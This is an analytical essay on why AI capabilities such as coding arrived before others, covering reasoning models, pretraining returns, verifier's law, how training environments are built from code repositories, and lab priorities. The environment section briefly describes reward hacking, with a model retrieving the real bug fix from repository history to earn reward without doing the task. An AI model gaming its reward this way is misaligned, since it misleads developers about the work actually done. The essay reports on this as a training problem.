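For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity. It then checked how well each predicted later models, mostly over the following six months. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had jumped ahead and were then improving roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. It still found acceleration when it prepared the data in four different ways.

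A speed-up on an index depends partly on how its makers built the scale. In Epoch's maths index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance. At 1 the chance is 73%, and at 2 it is 88%. Equal steps in ability are thus unequal steps in questions answered, and another reasonable scale would stretch some periods and squeeze others. This matters less when reasoning and non-reasoning models sit on the same scale at the same time.

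Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted the results best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that the lack of acceleration may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of setting.

That makes WeirdML a rare chance to separate the effect of developers' priorities from how easy a task is to improve at. It tests programming and a computer can score it, which is supposed to make maths and code easy to improve, but developers seem to have given it little attention. If automatic scoring were enough by itself, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated along with progress on the other three. I put only modest weight on this, because WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and Epoch warns that a real change of speed could have gone undetected.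 The tight limits on attempts and tools may also make the task harder to improve at, whatever developers do.

Epoch is cautious about what caused the acceleration. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models produce reasoning text, and spent more computing power on each answer. The study can show when progress accelerated, but not how much each of these changes contributed.

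In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist noted in 2026 that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began to improve about twice as fast. Some people credit that later change to coding agents, which help Anthropic's staff build new models. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations, with Anthropic's coming a year or so later. If so, each company's gains followed its own decision to use the method. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, so this explanation works only if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a small scale at first and expanded it much later.

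### Had the returns run out?

The strongest evidence that pretraining was still improving models is the progress of 2026, along with GPT-4.5's ten-point gain over GPT-4o. But a developer can lower loss by using more computing power or by using it better, and the usual account, that returns to pretraining had run out, is more defensible for one of these than for the other. Raschka wishes OpenAI had plotted its losses against training computation instead of dates, which would have separated the two effects.

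Some evidence suggests that better methods accounted for most of the improvement in models, at least at Anthropic. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. These include models that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan likewise says that most of the growth in capability has come from advances in algorithms. So in 2024, making a training run bigger with the methods then available may have improved models less than people had hoped, but it was wrong to conclude that pretraining was finished.

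The case for fixable failures comes mainly from a comment on LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and that this was widely known. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, which is about when METR's line bends. On gw's account, OpenAI finally solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used computing power it had been unable to use well before. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for one.

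gw doesn't claim to have proved this and offers it as the explanation that others must beat. It does fit the contrast with Anthropic, whose loss never stalled for anything like as long. OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also says that Astra brings together years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, although a company would probably say that about any flagship. If gw is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI systems are now speeding up pretraining research, as some people suspect, it should continue. The data up to November 2026 don't distinguish these possibilities.

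Failed runs at OpenAI can't explain why every other major developer took up reinforcement learning, but price can. A developer might spend $300 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning, in line with Dwarkesh Patel's rough figures. If every tenfold increase in spending on either stage improves the model by the same amount, the next such improvement costs another $9 million through reinforcement learning or $2.7 billion through pretraining. Reinforcement learning would be 300 times cheaper even if pretraining still worked as well as it ever had.

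Reinforcement learning's cost advantage shrinks as developers spend more on it. Once spending reaches $100 million, the next tenfold increase costs $900 million, a third of the cost of the tenfold increase in pretraining. One commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a similar point about the speed-up in METR's time horizons. The commenter thought it plausible that reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining in scale, and had almost done so for xAI's Grok 4. If the gains stopped there, the speed-up would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. On this view, developers would be expected to return to pretraining once reinforcement learning was no longer so much cheaper to scale. OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly about a year after the industry's rush into reasoning models, which fits this view, though the same timing would follow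 from gw's explanation.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of GPT-5 supports this. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less total computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and argued that extending the post-training of a smaller model was then the quicker way to get a better model. The arithmetic above is still a simplification. Nobody outside the companies knows how the gains from either stage grow with spending, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also requires many more tasks with answers that a program can check.

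Price is the best explanation of the three for the industry as a whole, though fixable failures probably also contributed at OpenAI. Developers' priorities played a real but limited part. OpenAI chose to work on mathematical reasoning in 2022, when it had no reason to look beyond pretraining, and that choice probably affected which company developed reasoning models first. By the end of 2024, the case for spending more on reinforcement learning hardly depended on what a developer wanted to build. OpenAI had by then tried both a larger base model, which became GPT-4.5, and reinforcement learning on a base no better than GPT-4o's, which produced o1. Of the two, o1 scored higher and came out first.

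## Why did coding mature early: money or ease?

Once developers could train models on checkable answers, they chose to start with mathematics and code. Coding agents then became dependable enough for daily work before most other kinds of agent. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, dates the change to around December 2025. From then on, he says, the company's staff could trust models with a significant part of their own work (*OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, edited interview, The Transcript Desk, 2026).

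There are three obvious reasons why coding might have come first. Two are reasons for a developer to prioritize it. Customers pay for coding tools, and AI companies employ a lot of programmers, so a better coding model helps them build the next model. The third is tractability, since code is easy to train on because a computer can run it and test the result.

### Why developers wanted better code

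OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, describes a loop in which customers' payments fund research and their needs "help guide research and capacity". By September 2026 OpenAI's products had more than a billion weekly users and reached 2.5 million businesses, but Friar gives no separate figure for coding. Even a large figure would be weak evidence that money caused coding's early lead, because people buy coding tools that already work. Only the revenue that AI developers expected before the tools were any good could have caused that lead.

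Users complained about the prose of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. According to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by telling developers that the company had put most of its effort on that model into reasoning, coding, engineering and similar skills. Coding was already ahead by then, so his remark better explains why it stayed ahead than how it got there.

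The early history suggests that customers' money wasn't the main reason coding matured early. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. They trace this use of reinforcement learning back to o1, which OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Dubois says o1-preview and even o3 were still mainly optimised for problems of that kind, such as programming contests. OpenAI later adapted the same tools to everyday software work.

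OpenAI started with programming contests, where a program could check the answers, even though hardly anyone pays for contest solutions. If expected sales had decided the order, it might have started with the bug fixes and spreadsheets that businesses need. It may still have seen contests as the quickest route to a product, in which case it wanted to make money but started with contests because they were easier.

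People at the labs talk openly about the benefit to research. Dubois says that with good enough models "you start to accelerate your own progress", especially in coding, because OpenAI's staff use the models to build research tools and help train later models. Friar reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. She says this work "can help improve the models and the infrastructure".

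Some outside evidence points to the same effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

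But this acceleration began after coding agents were already on sale, so it can't have produced the first good coding models. The hope of speeding up research may still have motivated developers from the start, and it is a good reason to keep investing.

Dubois also mentions an advantage of coding that doesn't depend on revenue. There is "nothing better than having the developer also be the end-user", he says, because the people who train the model notice what is wrong with its code. He would find it very difficult to know what to change in a model's legal work, since he doesn't understand the law.

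### Verifier's law

Some problems take much longer to solve than to check. A sudoku takes a while to fill in, but anyone can see quickly whether a finished grid is right. Other problems are the reverse. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but finding out whether it improves people's health takes years.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns this difference into a general rule. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable:

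- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at the same time
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions from better to worse.

Code that comes with good tests has the first three properties. Whether it has the fourth depends on how thorough the tests are. Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score, so code can have the fifth even though most tests only pass or fail a program.

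The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few cases that could have contradicted him. He also gives no scale of verifiability for testing whether the relationship is proportional. It is hard to doubt the more modest claim that accurate checks that are easy to run help training a great deal.

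In *Verifiability*, Karpathy explains the same idea in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can restart it, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. He expects creative and strategic work to lag because it doesn't meet these conditions.

Besides being easy to check, code is tractable because it is text, which language models already read and write, and because there is a huge supply of it, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper on robots run by large AI models. OpenAI trained its early coding model Codex on code from 54 million public repositories (collections of project files). By contrast, 50 people took a year to collect about 350 hours of robot movements for one well-known robotics dataset. The supply of examples also matters for reinforcement learning, which needs a base model that sometimes succeeds by itself.

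Developers can also make a task easier to check. In Wei's examples, a maths problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written down the answer, as does a programming problem once someone has written enough tests. A company can therefore make a task more tractable by paying for answers or tests. In coding, AI developers got much of this for free, because programmers had spent decades writing tests, saving old versions and publishing their work for their own reasons.

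### From a repository to a reward

A training environment is a simulated task setting with an automatic score. Barber and Denain describe how a repository can become one. With an invented bug, the steps are roughly these:

1. The builder takes a repository and returns it to the version just before someone fixed a known bug. Here, the program crashes on any invoice dated 29 February.
2. The builder writes the task: "Invoices dated 29 February crash the program. Find the cause and fix it."
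3. The builder packs the repository, an operating system and the usual programming tools into a container, which is a sealed software package that a computer can copy and reset cheaply.
4. The builder sets aside tests that the model can't see. Some fail because of the bug and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should go on passing, in case the fix breaks something else.
5. The model makes many separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the container. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it decides that it has finished.
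6. A grading program runs the hidden tests on each attempt. It gives 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails, and training shifts the model towards the successful attempts.

Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed. The average reward is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The earlier GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2. A rare success therefore strongly affects the model, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

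That is why builders adjust the difficulty carefully. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model succeeds 3% of the time, a batch of 64 attempts has about an 86% chance of including a success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 6%, and the model learns nothing from most batches. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer may drop the task for harder ones.

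The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. In the invoice example, the repository's history might still contain the real fix, and the model could look it up. Builders often have to repair a grader many times before it is hard to fool.

Code can pass its tests without cheating and still be poor work. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are much better designed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly reports that agents did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole and not just by algorithm. Coding's early lead is therefore partly limited to the kind of coding that tests can score.

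### Who pays for environments, and who chooses them

Companies now buy and sell these tasks on a large scale. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. Contracts often ran to six or seven figures a quarter, and buyers who wanted exclusive use paid four or five times as much. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

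Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize has an interest in persuading buyers that more expensive tasks are worth the money, but its calculation shows that buying cheap tasks doesn't necessarily save money.

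Market prices give a measure of how much easier it is to build training environments for coding than for computer use. Setting up a repository is cheap enough that a coding environment often contains only one task. To train a model to use office software, a builder first has to make a working copy of the software. Simple copies of websites cost around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack. If the Slack copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, on top of the cost of writing instructions and tests.

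Developers have been paying these prices anyway. Barber and Denain found that environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, were growing quickly in early 2026. One founder of an environment company said that labs focus on what is valuable and what they can quantify, and that office work is both. So money does seem to influence what developers make trainable after maths and code.

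Dubois says that some teams at OpenAI work on particular uses of the model and others on general skills, such as following instructions or deciding how long to think. His own team decides which improvements go into the final training run. A given release includes work from perhaps only half of the specialist teams, and the others catch up in the next version. A scheduling decision could therefore make a skill reach users one release later, but that delay is too short to change the order in which capabilities arrived.

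Dubois calls the choice of industries "a very proactive approach". He says the training method already works in many domains, so the main constraints are collecting the right data and finding people who care about a problem and have the expertise to work on it. He sees nothing deeply special about coding or maths that would stop OpenAI from optimising other fields the same way. But he also says that reinforcement learning is easier to apply where answers are easy to check, so by his account both priorities and ease matter.

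### Coding, mathematics, computer use and prose

Comparing four domains helps separate the effect of money from that of ease. The rows show how strong the commercial incentive was to develop each one, and the columns show how easily a program can check the results.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong commercial push | Coding: agents do a significant part of the work at AI companies | Computer use: good at short tasks, weak at long ones in mid-2026 |
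| Weak commercial push | Mathematics: proofs of famous open problems in 2026 | Prose: worse in GPT-5.2, by OpenAI's own account |

Coding had both advantages, so by itself it can't tell us which one mattered.

Mathematics earned AI developers little, but in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis, so rapid progress doesn't require large sales. Maths tasks are unusually cheap to make, because most need only a question and an answer, with no software to imitate. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought developers were losing interest in buying them, partly because skill at maths doesn't carry over to other work as well as developers had hoped.

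Priorities may still have mattered. Mathematics brought in little revenue, but researchers gave it a lot of attention. OpenAI had a team on competition maths by 2022 and trained o1 on maths problems. A fairer test of whether ease alone was enough is a domain where answers can be checked but which developers mostly ignored. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, seems to be one, and progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived.

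Cybersecurity complicates this. Dubois attributes its huge improvement to how easily a model's work can be tested, since anyone can try a supposed weakness and see whether it is real. But Claude Mythos Preview became very good at security without any training on it, so easy testing of security work can't explain that model's skill. AI may improve in a domain that has no budget or tests of its own if the domain is close enough to one that has both.

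Computer use is a test of what money can do when results are harder to check. Anthropic's first public version, in October 2024, scored 14.9% on the OSWorld benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of that test. But the old tasks take a person about two minutes, so the new benchmark has 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 13%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

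Longer tasks, rather than a new kind of difficulty, could account for most of the drop from 83.5% to 20.6%. The old tasks took agents about 30 steps. If every step is equally likely to go wrong and one error ruins the task, a score of 83.5% implies that the agent gets about 99.4% of its steps right. The new tasks took an earlier Claude model an average of 318 steps. At 99.4% per step, an agent would complete about 15% of them, somewhat less than the 20.6% Opus 4.8 managed.

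The calculation is crude, and the benchmark's creators don't think the errors are random. They found that agents could click and type well enough but forgot the user's instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked. The agents used less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own mistakes.

OSWorld 2.0 also shows how much work it takes to check tasks that are "hard to check". It required 31 imitation web services and an average of 27 checks per task, and only about 12% of the total score depends on a model's judgement. A program can mark most office work on a computer if somebody pays to build a simulated environment for it. Companies funded such environments later than those for coding and maths, which were the first domains for which they bought environments in large numbers. Computer use may therefore lag partly because it started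 later.

Prose had neither advantage. People disagree about what good writing is, and no program can settle the matter. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that when users complained that the model's writing was "unwieldy", Altman agreed that the company had got it wrong and blamed its focus on coding and reasoning. The priorities and ease explanations both predict that prose would lag, so the lag doesn't help us choose between them.

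The decline in writing quality is more informative. OpenAI already had a model that wrote better, GPT-4.5, since Altman hoped that future versions would improve on it. Good writing therefore didn't depend on a capability that had yet to arrive. OpenAI let the quality fall while it worked on other things, which is good evidence that priorities can make a capability worse. If OpenAI can restore the quality just by paying attention to it, that will also suggest that easy checking matters less than Wei and Karpathy think.

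The four cases suggest that ease contributed more than customers' money to coding's early lead. If money had mattered more, computer use should have matured before mathematics. But in every success, researchers had given attention to the domain itself or to a closely related one.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) asks whether the rapid progress that METR had measured in software was peculiar to software. METR estimated 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, from nine existing benchmarks and treated self-driving separately. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, its model for the chance of success is

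P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where t is the time that a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR used a β of about 0.6 where it couldn't estimate one. With that value, a model has a 50% chance on a task as long as its horizon, 35% on one twice as long and 23% on one four times as long.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
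|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes, sometimes more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

AI's time horizon on METR's software tasks fell in the middle of a group that also included school maths contests and hard science questions. If paying customers were the main reason for coding's lead, its horizon should have been well ahead of the others, because answering exam questions earns little money. The tasks in this group all come as text and have answers that a computer can mark.

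The results for computer use fit verifier's law less neatly. Its horizon was about 50 times shorter, which is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts it about two years behind, as METR says. But it was growing about as fast as the others. A simple reading of verifier's law would predict slower growth where checking is harder, so perhaps developers made up for the difficulty by spending more, or perhaps computer use was behind only because it started late. Agents may also have been bad at using a mouse. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. But clicking can't fully explain the gap, because agents did just as badly on a benchmark that let them read the web page's underlying structure.

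Tesla had an obvious commercial reason to want self-driving, but it too had to wait, because self-driving improved much more slowly. The comparison is loose, since METR had to use a different method and the system isn't a language model.

The gap between computer use and software may not have closed much since then. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that by 2026 the best measured horizon for software was more than ten hours. Putting OSWorld 2.0's median task length and best score into METR's formula gives a horizon of about 20 minutes for computer use, at least 30 times shorter. This estimate is rough because it treats every task as having the median length and assumes METR's usual value of β. The two sets of tasks also differ in how strictly they are marked.

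METR notes that nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Its study therefore compares checkable tasks mostly with other checkable tasks, and provides little evidence about work that only a person can judge.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers some of that work. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

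Few companies have much reason to train a model to mark philosophy, but an AI company would gain from a model that could design good tests of AI, much as it gains from one that writes its code. Dubois calls evaluation a bottleneck and says his team spends much of its time getting models to judge other models' work. The company's own staff are experts in the subject, but they lack a quick way to tell whether a new test is any good.

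## Do labs with different priorities get capabilities in a different order?

OpenAI and Anthropic released their first reasoning models and their first computer-use agents in opposite orders.

| Developer | First reasoning model | First computer-use agent | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Operator, 23 January 2025 | Reasoning, by 133 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's computer use, 22 October 2024 | Agent, by 125 days |

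Comparing labs is the closest thing to an experiment on whether priorities set the order. If agents needed reasoning models, Anthropic should have developed reasoning models before agents, as OpenAI did. But the comparison covers only two companies, and their priorities weren't randomly assigned. For example, Anthropic may have put effort into agents because its early results with them were good.

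OpenAI and Anthropic emphasised different capabilities in two releases less than six weeks apart. OpenAI introduced o1 with results in programming contests, a qualifying exam for the maths olympiad, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Anthropic then introduced its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with results in coding and tool use. The upgraded model solved 49.0% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the June version. Its score rose from 36.0% to 46.0% on the airline part of TAU-bench, where an agent has to deal with both a user and a set of tools.

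OpenAI's agent came later than Anthropic's but performed better. The model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the computer tasks in OSWorld, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). The previous best was 22.0%, which Anthropic's Claude reached when allowed extra steps. People complete about 72%. Reasoning may have produced much of OpenAI's gain, though OpenAI also had three more months to work on its agent.

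The reversal therefore depends on a low threshold for what counts as an agent. If an agent must score above 30% on OSWorld, the October release doesn't qualify, and Anthropic didn't have an agent before it had a reasoning model. There was no reversal for coding agents either, because Anthropic launched Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Had Claude 3.5 Sonnet already learned to reason?

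Anthropic's order would be weaker evidence if the October model had already received much of the training used to make reasoning models, and there are some signs that it had.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an autumn 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that the company's post-training was getting larger and included learning from human feedback "as well as other kinds of reinforcement learning", which he didn't specify. He credited both pretraining and post-training for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leap in programming.

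Post-training probably mattered more for the October upgrade. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* gives the upgraded model the same knowledge cutoff as the June version, April 2024. The two models also have the same pretraining loss in figures 机器之心 published in 2026. So Anthropic probably raised the SWE-bench score by almost 16 points without much new pretraining. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks would be an obvious way to do that, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

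*OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news item about o1, reports that for some months before o1 came out, Anthropic had also been having Claude generate thinking text that users couldn't see. It adds that OpenAI took the idea much further. A developer can get a model to write such text just by asking, so this doesn't show that Anthropic had trained Claude to reason at length.

Release dates can't show which lab discovered what first. The strongest evidence of this is Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he wrote that Anthropic was among the companies that found, during 2024, that reinforcement learning on chains of thought greatly improved results in maths and coding contests. Anthropic therefore had the method, at least in experiments, before it sold a reasoning model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) raises a similar possibility, that the large American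 labs may have made breakthroughs like DeepSeek's and kept them private.

None of this proves that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same training as o1. If its training was similar, the October release is weaker evidence that a developer can build agents without training a model to reason, but stronger evidence for the priorities explanation. Two companies would have had much the same method, and the one that applied it to contest problems would have got a reasoning model first, while the one that applied it to software and tools would have got an agent.

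Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* shows that teaching Claude to use a computer took some specific effort. The company says it trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. Claude had to learn to count pixels accurately so that it could click in the right place. The work took a lot of trial and error and drew on earlier research into tool use and images.

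The resulting skill spread to other software faster than the researchers expected. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when it met an obstacle. OpenAI attributed the same ability in Operator to reasoning, but Anthropic did not present this version of Claude as a reasoning model.

### How Claude differs from other models

Two product launches could differ by accident, but a systematic difference should show up across many tests and several generations of models. Epoch AI found such a difference in late 2025 when it analysed the benchmark scores behind its capability index.

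The method is principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences between models. A small example with invented scores shows how it works.

| Model | Agent test | Maths test | Sum, compared with the average | Agent score minus maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −40 | +20 |
| B | 10 | 30 | −40 | −20 |
| C | 70 | 50 | +40 | +20 |
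| D | 50 | 70 | +40 | −20 |

The sum separates the weak models, A and B, from the strong ones, C and D. It accounts for 80% of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The difference accounts for the other 20% and separates the models that lean towards agent tasks from those that lean towards maths. With dozens of benchmarks, a computer searches for the weighted sum that accounts for the most variance, then for the next best one at right angles to the first (roughly, one that doesn't repeat the same information).

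Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component, which Epoch calls general capability, captured about half the variance in benchmark scores. All the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size on this component, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest.

The second component was much smaller, and was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data of the same shape. Four tests of agents had positive weights, including OSWorld and a test in which models play the factory-building game *Factorio*. Two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced maths problems, had negative weights. Epoch's analyst showed these weights to a colleague, who said the pattern was Claude's.

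The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Both groups include reasoning models and older models without reasoning training, so the difference between the companies persisted after they began training models to reason.

A high score on the second component means a model is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than its general level would suggest. A strong Claude model could still beat a weak OpenAI model at maths. The component doesn't include dates, so it bears on the order of arrival only indirectly. A lab whose models lean towards agent tasks will tend to pass a given agent threshold at a lower level of general capability, and so earlier in its own sequence of models.

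Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models. If those were often from the same company, this would have made each company's models look more alike than they are.

According to Epoch, Anthropic seems to be making Claude this way on purpose. That may be true of 2025, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't describe it as a long-standing plan. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked him what had changed in the three years since they last spoke. Amodei said progress had been about as fast as he expected, but he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". So Anthropic may have come to favour coding partly because it was going well.

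### Deep and contingent worlds

A single component could account for half the variance for two different reasons. In what Epoch calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improving each one takes unrelated work, but developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

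Epoch gives a historical example of each world. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models looked more like the deep world, because learning to predict web text was enough for them to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

To the extent that capabilities depend on general ability, they arrive in order of how much of it they need, and a developer can speed up the whole sequence but can't rearrange it. To the extent that they depend on what developers invest in, a developer that moves funding from maths to agents gets agents sooner and maths later.

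Benchmark scores alone can't settle whether a lab's priorities affect the order in which it gets capabilities, because scores can rise together whether or not the capabilities share a cause. Suppose a company has two teams that share nothing, and each year one raises the company's coding score by ten points while the other raises its maths score by ten. After five years the two scores are perfectly correlated because the company funded both teams every year, but they would be just as correlated if one ability had raised both.

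Epoch takes the Claude component as "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and without similar investment its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy them if improving general ability improved every skill. But Epoch notes that developers could buy these environments and still get large gains on unrelated tasks.

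Amodei says that this is why Anthropic builds them. He told Patel that the aim is to train on a wide enough range of tasks for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. He compared this with pretraining, where OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow range of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and didn't generalise well. GPT-2 generalised better after training on a broad sample of the web. On this view, what models gained from reinforcement learning in 2024 seemed to depend on developers' priorities because the training was still narrow, and it should depend on them less as developers add more kinds of task.

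Patel was unconvinced and asked why companies are paying to teach models to use Slack if models will soon learn new tools as they go. Amodei's answer explains the spending only if training on Slack helps with many other things, and he gave no measurements of how much it helps.

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers haven't trained on, then checking whether its scores rise with general capability. If they do, models are gaining some ability that nobody targeted directly. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would distort the choice of benchmark.

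WeirdML comes fairly close to what Epoch wants, since developers seem to have paid it little attention. In Epoch's analysis, its weight on the general component was 0.26, slightly above the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which every major lab cares about, so some ability evidently carries over. But progress on the second version of WeirdML didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived, so it seems to have missed the extra gains that developers achieved elsewhere. This looks like a mixture of the two worlds. WeirdML is also only a mild test, because its tasks involve writing code, which developers train on heavily.

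### Coding and science scores by lab

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, looks for differences between labs using just two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified for coding and GPQA Diamond for science. Across 34 models from ten labs, the two scores had a correlation of 0.72. The square of that is 0.52, so a straight line through the coding scores accounts for about half the variation in the science scores. The line is

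predicted science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

A model's residual is its actual science score minus this prediction, so a positive residual means the model is better at science than its coding score would predict. Anthropic's main models had an average residual of −6.9 points, which means they were relatively stronger at coding, and Google's averaged +5.5.

| Model | Coding | Science | Residual |
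|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.3 | 73.3 | +5.7 |
| o1 | 41.0 | 78.0 | +10.6 |
| o3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | +5.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 59.4 | −12.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 68.0 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 91.3 | +3.5 |

These figures put two capabilities in opposite orders at the two companies if the thresholds are 70% in science and 50% in coding. OpenAI passed the science threshold with o1-preview and the coding threshold only with o3. Anthropic was above 60% in coding with Claude 3.7 Sonnet while still below 70% in science. A lean of this size can therefore swap two milestones that are close together, but the result depends on the choice of thresholds. If the science threshold is 60%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the first Claude model in Amin's data to pass both, and the two companies no longer show opposite orders.

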